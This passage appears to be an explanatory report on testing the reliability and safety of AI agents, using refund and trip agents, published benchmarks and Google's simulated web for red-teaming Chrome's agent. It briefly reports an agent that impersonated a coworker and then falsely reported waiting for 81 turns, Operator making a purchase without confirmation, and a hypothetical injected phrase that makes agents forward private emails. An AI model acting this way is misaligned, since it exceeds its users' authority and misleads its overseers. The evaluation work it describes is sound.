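The retailer should set its release conditions before seeing the results, or it may end up accepting whatever the agent achieved. It might require an upper bound of 0.1% on forbidden refunds, a lower bound of 90% on conversations handled correctly, and a pass^8 of at least 80%. The agent should have to meet each condition separately. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest of the time would still have a good average.

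They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed pilot to live use, much as an aircraft needs certification before it enters service. The right levels depend on whether anyone reviews the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to staff who approve every refund, but unacceptable if it pays customers directly. The retailer could therefore start by having staff approve everything and use their corrections as further test cases.

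### Retesting after every change

A passing result applies only to the version the retailer tested. A reworded instruction, a renamed field in the order database or a longer refund window can change the agent's behaviour, just as a new model can. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests automatically after each update, with an alert when any measure drops by a statistically significant amount. They also recommend regular reruns even when nobody has changed the agent, because the data and services around it still change.

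To compare two versions, the retailer should run both on the same cases and look at those that one passes and the other fails. Suppose that in 600 cases, the new version passes five that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one passed. The success rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Yu and colleagues use to compare models in CXBench.

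Test cases also become less useful over time. Engineers who work with the same cases for months get to know them, and their fixes start to raise the test score more than they improve the service. The retailer needs to keep adding test cases from recent conversations and from every failure that customers report.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

Pass^k measures only how an agent varies when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure reliability more broadly in a study they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They surveyed practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail.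 Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks constraints and how much harm results. They leave out deliberate attacks.

They turn these concerns into 12 measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
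| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that need editing to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests (three measures) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
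| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher stated confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken constraint |
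| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that had one |

On outcome consistency, the erratic agent scores 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always fails, so an agent that fails every task still gets a perfect score. The consistency score is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, with the two action measures counting as one. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is scored separately as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity.

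Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The benchmarks were 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA's 165 questions, which an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The researchers ran each task five times and, where possible, turned off random sampling in the model's output. They say turning it off may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

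In the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. The tests also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and changed field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any constraints.

Over the two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

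Most agents performed well despite tool faults and changed formats, but some were sensitive to wording. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* page shows that one agent kept 94% of its accuracy after rewording, while another kept 70%.

Newer models broke far fewer constraints on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. Most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying which τ-bench tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, the retailer couldn't use the agent's confidence to decide which refunds to send to staff.

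### Why reliability rose more on τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structure may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They add that benchmark difficulty or the way they ran the tests could also have contributed. They used only two benchmarks, with a different harness for each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of open-endedness from other differences. *New Paper*, the team's summary of an earlier draft that covered 14 models, called the findings tentative.

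Another explanation is the Brier score. If an agent always claims to be certain, its Brier score equals its accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all agents on τ-bench. More accurate models would therefore score higher on τ-bench reliability even if nothing else about them improved.

An earlier set of results for 13 agents fits this explanation. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 airline tasks, the least accurate agent (32.1%) has a reliability of 0.69 and the most accurate (83.1%) has 0.88. The difference in their predictability scores, 0.41 and 0.87, accounts for about four-fifths of that gap. On GAIA, where agents were better calibrated, Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page lists a reliability of 0.76 for an agent with 20.0% accuracy and 0.80 for one with 74.7%. The team may have corrected its calculation of outcome consistency after publishing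 these figures, but this would not change the predictability scores.

So the steeper rise on τ-bench is weak evidence that structure helps agents become more reliable. One recent model's scores on the two benchmarks are better evidence. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a reliability of 0.89 on what is almost certainly τ-bench and 0.79 on the other benchmark. Most of that difference is in consistency, which is 0.84 on the first and 0.61 on the second. Live web pages and a wide choice of routes could plausibly cause the lower consistency, although results from a single model don't prove it.

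### Whether better models make this unnecessary

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy as long as agents make mistakes, because two equally accurate agents can still differ widely in how consistently they behave. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfectly accurate agent, which would be consistent by definition and could truthfully claim complete confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

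The objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 90% average success, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99% it is between 92% and 99%, and at 99.9% it is between 99.2% and 99.9%. If an agent reaches 99% or higher on a bounded task, repeated runs will add little information beyond the average.

Robustness still needs its own tests, because high accuracy on one set of wordings does not show how an agent performs when customers phrase things differently. Some other measures matter less for certain uses. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should vary its output, and that an agent with several good routes to a result need not always take the same one.

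### Errors in the tests themselves

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues in 2025 had found errors in the other 24. Some answer keys listed the wrong passenger details, and others contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy said it could not cancel. Some task descriptions were ambiguous. Others asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

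The errors lowered scores considerably. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks shows a best accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. The errors also distorted other measures. An agent that solves a task and confidently says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that predictability improved for almost every agent once they removed the faulty tasks. *SEATauBench* uses newer versions of the airline and shop tasks that include corrections, but the telecoms tasks had received no such update.

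The audit found these errors after researchers had used the tasks for more than a year, so a retailer should expect errors in its own answer keys too. When the agent fails a test, someone should read the conversation before trying to fix the agent, because the key may have rejected a correct refund. Staff should also read a sample of the passes, because a wrong key can accept a forbidden refund.

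### Right outcomes, broken procedure

CXBench shows that a test can miss procedural failures if it checks only the final records. In one example, a bank customer reports an unauthorised transaction. If the bank requires written confirmation of an oral report, a US rule called Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so and give the address for sending it. Two agents may file identical disputes even though only one gave this notice. Yu and colleagues call the run without the notice a "false-pass", meaning that the outcome is right but the agent broke a procedural requirement.

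Seven models each attempted the 120 tasks once, for 840 runs in total. The final records were correct in 69.3% of runs, but only 13.8% of all runs had correct records and also followed the required procedure. The other 466 runs with correct records were false passes, or four in five of the runs that a check of the records alone would have accepted. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.7% of runs did so and followed the procedure.

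Taking procedure into account also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 each reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed both the outcome and procedure checks in 13.3% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 21.7%. Their intervals overlap, though, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant.

A language model judge alone accounted for 329 of the 466 false-passes, so the result depends heavily on that judge. An expert graded 120 of the traces, and the judge agreed on 88.3% of them. The published precision and recall figures imply that the expert passed 27 traces and the judge passed 33, so the judge was slightly more lenient on this sample. However, Yu and colleagues had used these traces to refine the judge, and all the traces came from one small model, so the judge may be less accurate on other conversations.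 Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra raised the share of runs that passed both checks only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

The scoring rules matter more than the choice of judge. A run fails on procedure if it misses any requirement, however minor. In the standard setup, the agent drafts an action and the surrounding software submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit actions itself, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. It rose to 18.3% when Yu and colleagues removed the checks on the submission step.

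They also say that a failure under CXBench's rules is not a finding that the agent broke the law. The 13.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents comply with regulations. Still, the gap between the two checks is too large for the judge's errors to explain, and a retailer checking only its refund records would miss such failures.

Hard limits in the refund tool prevent some violations, but they do not cover what the agent tells customers. The retailer will therefore have to keep checking the traces for promises and missing explanations.

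### What projects actually check

Few teams appear to do all of this, and most of those Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published documentation, code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026.

In 152 of the projects, an agent could gain similar powers through several routes, such as a command line, a browser and a file tool. A control on one route may not cover the others. Of these projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, 70% had sandboxing and 66% had permission rules. In 155 projects, passwords or access keys could leak through the configuration, and 64% of those projects had visible measures to manage or hide these credentials.

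Tests were patchier than controls. Most checked that basic functions worked, but few covered the limits of what an agent may do, hostile input, or failures that develop over several tool calls. Projects also seldom tested a whole risky sequence, from untrusted content through the model's decision to the resulting action.

Dai and colleagues recorded only what was visible in each project, so their counts include sandbox settings that may not work and leave out companies' private tests. The risks they list are situations that need review, and they did not confirm any as vulnerabilities. Almost half of the projects were coding assistants or other software-engineering agents, and a fifth were personal assistants, so most had broader powers than a refund agent.

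The same gaps could easily occur in a refund agent. Its developers might test that the refund tool works and that a $250 refund waits for approval, but never test what happens when a customer asks for the money in two payments of $125.

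## Why test results do not carry over to open-ended use

The retailer can test its refund agent on past conversations because next month's customers will ask for much the same things. The trip agent's developer can't, for reasons that fit into five premises:

1. Test results support claims only about conditions like those the testers sampled.
2. Open-ended requests, and the websites they lead to, have no known and stable distribution.
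3. The possible combinations of services outgrow any test set.
4. Showing that severe failures are rare takes a very large number of tests.
5. Attackers choose the inputs that testers missed.

If these premises hold, testing alone cannot establish that an open-ended agent has a low rate of severe failures, meaning those that do serious harm, such as sending private documents to a stranger or a large payment to the wrong company. An agent may still do no serious harm for years, even though its developer could not have shown this beforehand. Tests can still support modest claims, and stronger ones when the developer has other evidence.

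### What a sample can represent

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will meet in use. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another because the sites use it differently. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

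A system's operational profile is the engineering term for the mix of demands it meets in use. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the hazard statements for chemical substances from saved web pages. The weakest model made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed 30 of 70 runs on substances with two or more. That model should fail about 34% of the time if four in five real requests concern substances with two or more statements, but about 9% if only one in five does. These rates are rough because the test used only nine substances, but any average over easy and hard tasks depends on the mix in the same way.

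The best objection is that general capability transfers to new tasks, and open-ended agents would be useless if it did not. A conventional program has separate code for each function, whereas a model that can fill in forms on many websites can often fill in a form it has never seen.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that test results carry over only partly to open-ended use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to seek out information itself. Consistency did not carry over between benchmarks either, as GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on open-ended questions than on airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also point to agents that failed in live use after their makers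 had judged them capable. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, for example, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such incidents show that internal assessments can miss serious failures, but not how often.

Incomplete transfer matters far more for some claims than for others. Suppose a share u of real tasks is unlike anything in the test set. If the agent fails at rate b on familiar tasks and at rate w on unfamiliar ones, its overall failure rate is:

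(1 − u) × b + u × w

If 5% of tasks are unfamiliar, an agent that succeeds on 90% of familiar tasks will succeed on between 85.5% and 90.5% of all tasks, however it performs on the unfamiliar ones. The test average is therefore still a fair guide to overall success. A claim of at most one severe failure in 10,000 tasks depends much more on the unfamiliar tasks. Even if the agent never fails severely on familiar tasks, the claim holds only if it fails severely on at most one in 500 unfamiliar ones, and the developer has tested none of those. The agent's general capability makes a low rate of severe failure on unfamiliar tasks plausible, but it does not show what that rate is.

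### Requests and websites that keep changing

In open-ended use, nobody can say how often each possible task will occur, so a developer cannot deal with unfamiliar tasks by finding out what users ask for and testing the agent on that. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's general-purpose reliability over all possible tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. The definition is sound, but it cannot be applied to open-ended use without those frequencies.

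Usage logs are of limited help. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a category's share of use as a range. If m of M logged tasks fall in the category, the share lies between m/(s + M) and (m + s)/(s + M), where s is the weight given to use not yet logged. With s set to 2, a category that never appears in 1,000 logged tasks could still make up 0.2% of use. Lowering that limit below one in 10,000 would take about 20,000 logged tasks with none in the category, all from a period in which usage stayed the same, and someone would have to think of the category in order to check for it.

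Usage is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Airlines redesign their booking pages, and developers release new models. Users who have seen the agent book a train may next ask it to dispute a bill, so a good record can lead to harder requests.

One could argue that deployment solves this problem by supplying huge samples. Live tasks come from the true distribution, whatever it is, and a popular agent can handle more of them in a day than a test team could write in a year. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes and answers a message in which the software engineer Derek Jones makes a similar point about driverless cars. A test fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, but 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years.

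Strigini replies that judging a system after mass use is different from deciding whether to allow mass use. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether it will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the defects. Early users of agents would likewise bear the risk of testing them through mass use.

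Live data is also weaker evidence than its volume suggests. In a log, an email that leaks a salary looks like any other sent email, so the provider may count only the failures that users notice and report. The average over all users may also be a poor guide to how the agent performs for someone whose accounts and requests are unusual. Live data is still the best way to deal with an unknown distribution, but it is available only after release and becomes somewhat less useful whenever the agent or the websites change.

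### Combinations of services

A general agent can carry information from any service it uses to any other. With n services, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of source and destination. Four services, such as email, a calendar, an airline and a bank, have 12 pairs, and 40 services have 1,560. Direction matters because copying a receipt from the bank into an email risks a leak, while copying an account number from an email into the bank's transfer form risks paying a fraudster.

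As services are added, the number of possible chains grows faster for longer chains. Four services allow 24 ordered chains of three different services, and 40 allow 59,280. The content passed along each chain can also vary in countless ways. A failure may occur only when the whole chain runs, even if every service in it works as its owner intended. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

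Testers can, however, design scenarios so that every important combination appears at least once, rather than sampling combinations at random. The number of pairs is not an obstacle by itself. A task that carries data forward through five services covers up to 10 ordered pairs, so fewer than 170 well-chosen tasks could cover all 1,560. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible if testers can automate the tests or have a realistic simulation in which they have high confidence.

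Scenario coverage cannot produce a failure rate, because testers choose scenarios for variety and not in proportion to use. One clean run through a pair of services is also little evidence of how the agent will handle other content passing between them. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot assume continuity in software. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five, but a program can fail on one particular combination of events and work on all similar ones. Agents have this problem too, since a small change of wording can alter what they do. Coverage is most useful for finding faults along routes that testers already consider dangerous, such as any route from text that strangers can edit to an action that spends money.

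### How errors compound over long tasks

Testers might try to avoid the growth in combinations by measuring single steps and using those measurements to calculate the success rate for long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the probability that all 50 steps of a task succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 69 steps, the probability falls below one half.

Errors at different steps of a real task are not independent. If tasks have 50 steps and each step has a 1% chance of error, anywhere from 50% to 99% of tasks can finish without an error, depending on how the errors cluster. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of tasks, which go wrong at every step, the other 99% are error-free. If no task contains more than one error, half of all tasks contain one.

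Agents can also recover from some errors. An agent that opens the wrong page can go back, and loses only time. If the agent repairs half its errors before they affect the result, success over 50 independent steps rises to 78%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 95%. But a mistaken payment or a message to the wrong person remains even if the agent notices the error at the next step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when recovery fails by tracing errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

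Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. Another limitation is that a language model did the annotation. The study is better evidence that undetected errors persist than of how common they are.

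Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones is also uncertain. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task, so its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. On this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99.99% success only on tasks that take a person about five seconds. The tasks it completes 50% of the time would be 3.1 times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. METR measured a larger gap, of four to six times, but had too few tasks to measure success rates such as 95% with confidence.

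Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether it does. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has a constant chance of failure per minute, the average curve still looks as though the chance falls, because most successes at greater lengths come from the easier tasks.

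Repeating the same task shows how far its difficulty determines the outcome. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found evidence against a constant or falling chance of failure for five leading models in an older version of the data. In the newer version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify. A developer who has tested only short tasks therefore has no settled rule for predicting performance on long ones.

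### The number of tests that rare failures require

By the 3/n bound, a developer needs about 30,000 representative tasks with no severe failures to claim, with 95% confidence, that the severe failure rate is at most one in 10,000 tasks. Repeats of the same task don't count as independent tests.

Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable runs across nine substances and put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted each substance once, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of three models beat the best model alone. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) treats every response as an independent trial and extrapolates to sustained use. This approach is reasonable for repeated use of the same prompts, but not for new kinds of requests.

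Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

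Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will survive a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only one half. The same reasoning applies to a cautious release. If a provider doubles an agent's total number of tasks after each stage without a severe failure, the next stage has an even chance of containing the first one, unless the provider has other grounds for confidence.

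Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that appeared most often were found and fixed first, and the rest took longer and longer to find.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the 8.8 billion miles in Jones's comparison. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot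 provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Reliability testing is more practical for agents than for flight computers. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers can establish even extreme reliability for a system that operates slowly but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. The trip agent is closer to that system than to a flight computer, because a user gives it a few tasks a week and the developer can run thousands in parallel. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $3.61 per airline conversation. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $108,000, although real trips would probably cost more.

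Judging the results may cost more than running the tests. If a person needs ten minutes to check each trip, 30,000 trips take 5,000 hours. A large developer could still afford this, so for failure rates near one in 10,000, the main obstacle is getting a representative sample. For a failure rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million tasks without a failure, and the amount of testing would also be a serious obstacle.

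In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) proposed measuring crashes, which are more common than deaths. About a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, and seat belts and airbags will continue to stop most crashes from becoming fatal. A developer of an AI agent could likewise count misaddressed drafts and wrong dates, which are far more common than disasters. But Bishop's reasoning depends on a fairly stable link between crashes and deaths. An agent's small errors may not predict disasters in the same way, because an agent that rarely gets a date wrong may still be easy to trick into emptying an inbox.

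### Adding prior evidence to the tests

The best reply to the demand for 30,000 tests is that developers usually know more about a system than its test record shows. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can seldom justify a complete one.

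Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe it, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is at or below the goal ε. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p, where p is greater than ε, is at least:

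θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the claim is that it is at least as safe as one. To support the claim, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

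The same formula applies to agents, for example with a goal of one severe failure in a million tasks and a claim of one in 10,000, again with 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 50% | about 30,000 |
| 10% | about 52,000 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the testing by three-quarters, but the assessor has to justify the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. The closest equivalent for an agent is a hard limit in the harness, such as a rule that it can pay only companies on a fixed list. That rule supports high confidence about payments but none about what the agent writes in emails. A good record from earlier models is weaker support because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two products are, as Littlewood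 and Strigini point out for software in general.

Even with a strong prior, a change to the system can require extensive new testing. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million miles and the maker then updates the software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the method requires about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it requires about 170 million, more than the first version needed, because the original 90% belief applied only to that version. At the agent's failure rates, the equivalent figures are roughly 2,000 and 19,000 more tasks without a failure. The same calculation applies when the car moves to another city. A major website redesign is a comparable change for a browsing agent.

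The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and equally likely to fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the independence assumption and finds that failures in consecutive tests call for still more testing. Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume that a system and its use will not change, but he still finds such calculations useful because they expose claims that would be too optimistic even under ideal conditions. For an open-ended agent, conservative Bayesian inference is most helpful when someone has already restricted what the agent can do.

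### Attackers and the inputs testers miss

The calculations so far assume that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent forward private emails, and appears by chance in one task in a million. A representative test of 30,000 tasks would miss it about 97% of the time, and in ordinary use it would do little harm. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can put it in product reviews that thousands of agents read. The failure rate then depends on how widely the attacker can spread the phrase. The test result was accurate for ordinary use, but it can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate under attack.

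Testers can respond by attacking the agent themselves, which should find weaknesses that random sampling would miss. If they find none, they have learned only that their methods and budget were not enough to find any. Software can contain many obscure faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly affect reliability in ordinary use, so testers have little reason to hunt for each one, but an attacker needs only one that can be triggered on purpose.

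### Why people trust human assistants

People give human assistants access to their inboxes and credit cards after an interview and a few references, without first requiring 30,000 failure-free tasks. Demanding this of an agent could mean rejecting one that does less harm than the person it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of reasoning for robotic surgery, where humans are so prone to failure that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

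This is a good objection to requiring statistical proof before any use, but it doesn't show that testing alone is enough. Employers also rely on things like a human assistant's work history, legal responsibility and ability to explain a decision. They tend to start with small tasks and withhold the bank password. An agent's owner can take some of the same precautions, especially limiting the agent's authority.

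It is also hard to compare agents with people quantitatively. Kalra and Paddock could use human drivers as a benchmark because the United States records road deaths and estimates the miles people drive. No comparable statistics exist on how often human assistants book the wrong flight or email the wrong client. To claim that an agent is safer than a human assistant, a developer would have to measure both on the same kinds of task.

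A polished summary from an agent is weaker evidence of accuracy than one from a person. An employer can reasonably infer from a careful, well-written summary that a human assistant has read the documents. But Reid and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable in different ways from people, and often invent answers or misstate their confidence.

Finally, every copy of an agent shares the same model and its weaknesses, whereas a human assistant's bad habit affects only one employer. An agent that handles a million tasks a day and fails severely on one in 10,000 would cause 100 severe failures a day. If these failures have a common cause, such as a redesigned payment page that the model misreads, they could all happen within hours, before anyone can learn from the first.

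## Testing agents on simulated and live websites

The trip agent's developer needs somewhere to run thousands of test trips before users rely on the agent. The test websites should behave like real ones. Every run should start from the same conditions, so that a different result reflects a change in the agent. No run should spend money, send messages or otherwise affect anyone outside the test. The developer also needs a way to check whether the agent booked the right trip.

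Making a test realistic can conflict with making it repeatable and easy to check. A real airline's site is fully realistic, but its fares change between runs, a completed booking costs money, and the developer can't read the airline's records to confirm it. On a copy of the site, the developer can reset every booking and query the database, but has to recreate whatever might confuse an agent, such as a sold-out fare, a slow page or a pop-up. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar conflict between realism, repeatability and scale. Scale is a problem because building tests by hand is slow. The paper reports that one benchmark, a simulated company with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 hours of work, or 17 hours per task.

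### Google's mirror dimension

In November 2026, Google's engineers described a synthetic version of the web that they use to test auto browse, the agent in Chrome. They call it a "mirror dimension".

A test starts with an ordinary request, such as downloading a podcast from YouTube. The agent opens www.youtube.com in a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window, inside an isolated sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and passes it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real site. The proxy returns a generated page, which the agent sees at YouTube's real address.

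Chrome would normally block this, because attackers on a network use the same method to impersonate websites. A site proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser accepts only if it traces back to an authority the browser trusts. Google therefore adds its own authority to those the sandboxed Chrome trusts, and the proxy issues a matching certificate for each site the agent visits. An outside attacker would need administrator rights on an ordinary user's computer to do the same.

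The generated sites also have to save the results of the agent's actions, such as items added to a shopping cart. A person describes the user journeys to test, and a team of agents builds the site. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include product filters, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then look at the pages, click and type, and report problems such as forms that accept invalid input or layouts that break on small screens. The builder fixes the problems and the critics check again, since a fix can introduce a new fault. Google counts thousands of simulated websites but elsewhere refers to hundreds of interactive pages that keep state, so it is unclear how many sites can support a complete task.

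Google controls the server, so its engineers can plant hostile instructions anywhere on a page and at any step of a task. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), an engineer working by hand can create and test a few dozen attacks a day, while the automated pipeline generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer.

That figure counts the attacks Google can produce and doesn't show how many of them auto browse resists. Neither the engineers' description of the build nor Mediasat's account of the post includes a task success rate, an attack success rate or a comparison between simulated and live sites. The missing comparison matters most, because developers need to know how well simulated results predict live ones to make claims about the real web.

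### Whether simulated results predict live ones

Google's critic agents check that a generated site works, but a working site can still differ from the real site whose address it uses. *Weblica* (2026), which generated about 2,800 sites for training agents, found that the sites converged on a narrow range of styles and content unless their category and appearance were deliberately varied. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), says that simulated sites often poorly model delays, changing interfaces and the behaviour of real users. An agent can then learn patterns specific to the simulation.

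Copying real sites closely might reduce these differences. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent clones a real website along with a database that the success check can query directly. This makes success much easier to check, but the clone contains only the features the coding agent reproduced.

Yuan and colleagues use four agents to plan a task, build a site for it, add nuisances such as cookie notices and slow loading, and confirm in a browser that the task is solvable. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. The sites have no server behind them, so they can't reproduce seat availability that changes by the second or two customers competing for the same seat. Yuan and colleagues discuss this limitation more openly than most.

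Yuan and colleagues support their claim that results carry over by noting that the leading models finished in the same order on an independent benchmark. That order covers only three models, and two random orderings of three models match one time in six. The models also differed, since Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 while the other benchmark used GPT-5. Even matching rankings would not establish a success rate on live sites, because every model could score 20 percentage points lower there and keep its rank.

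The generated tasks also provide little evidence about serious mistakes, because only 13 of the 934 involve irreversible actions without an obvious warning. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such situations on real sites. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall at 75.9%, completed three of the 13.

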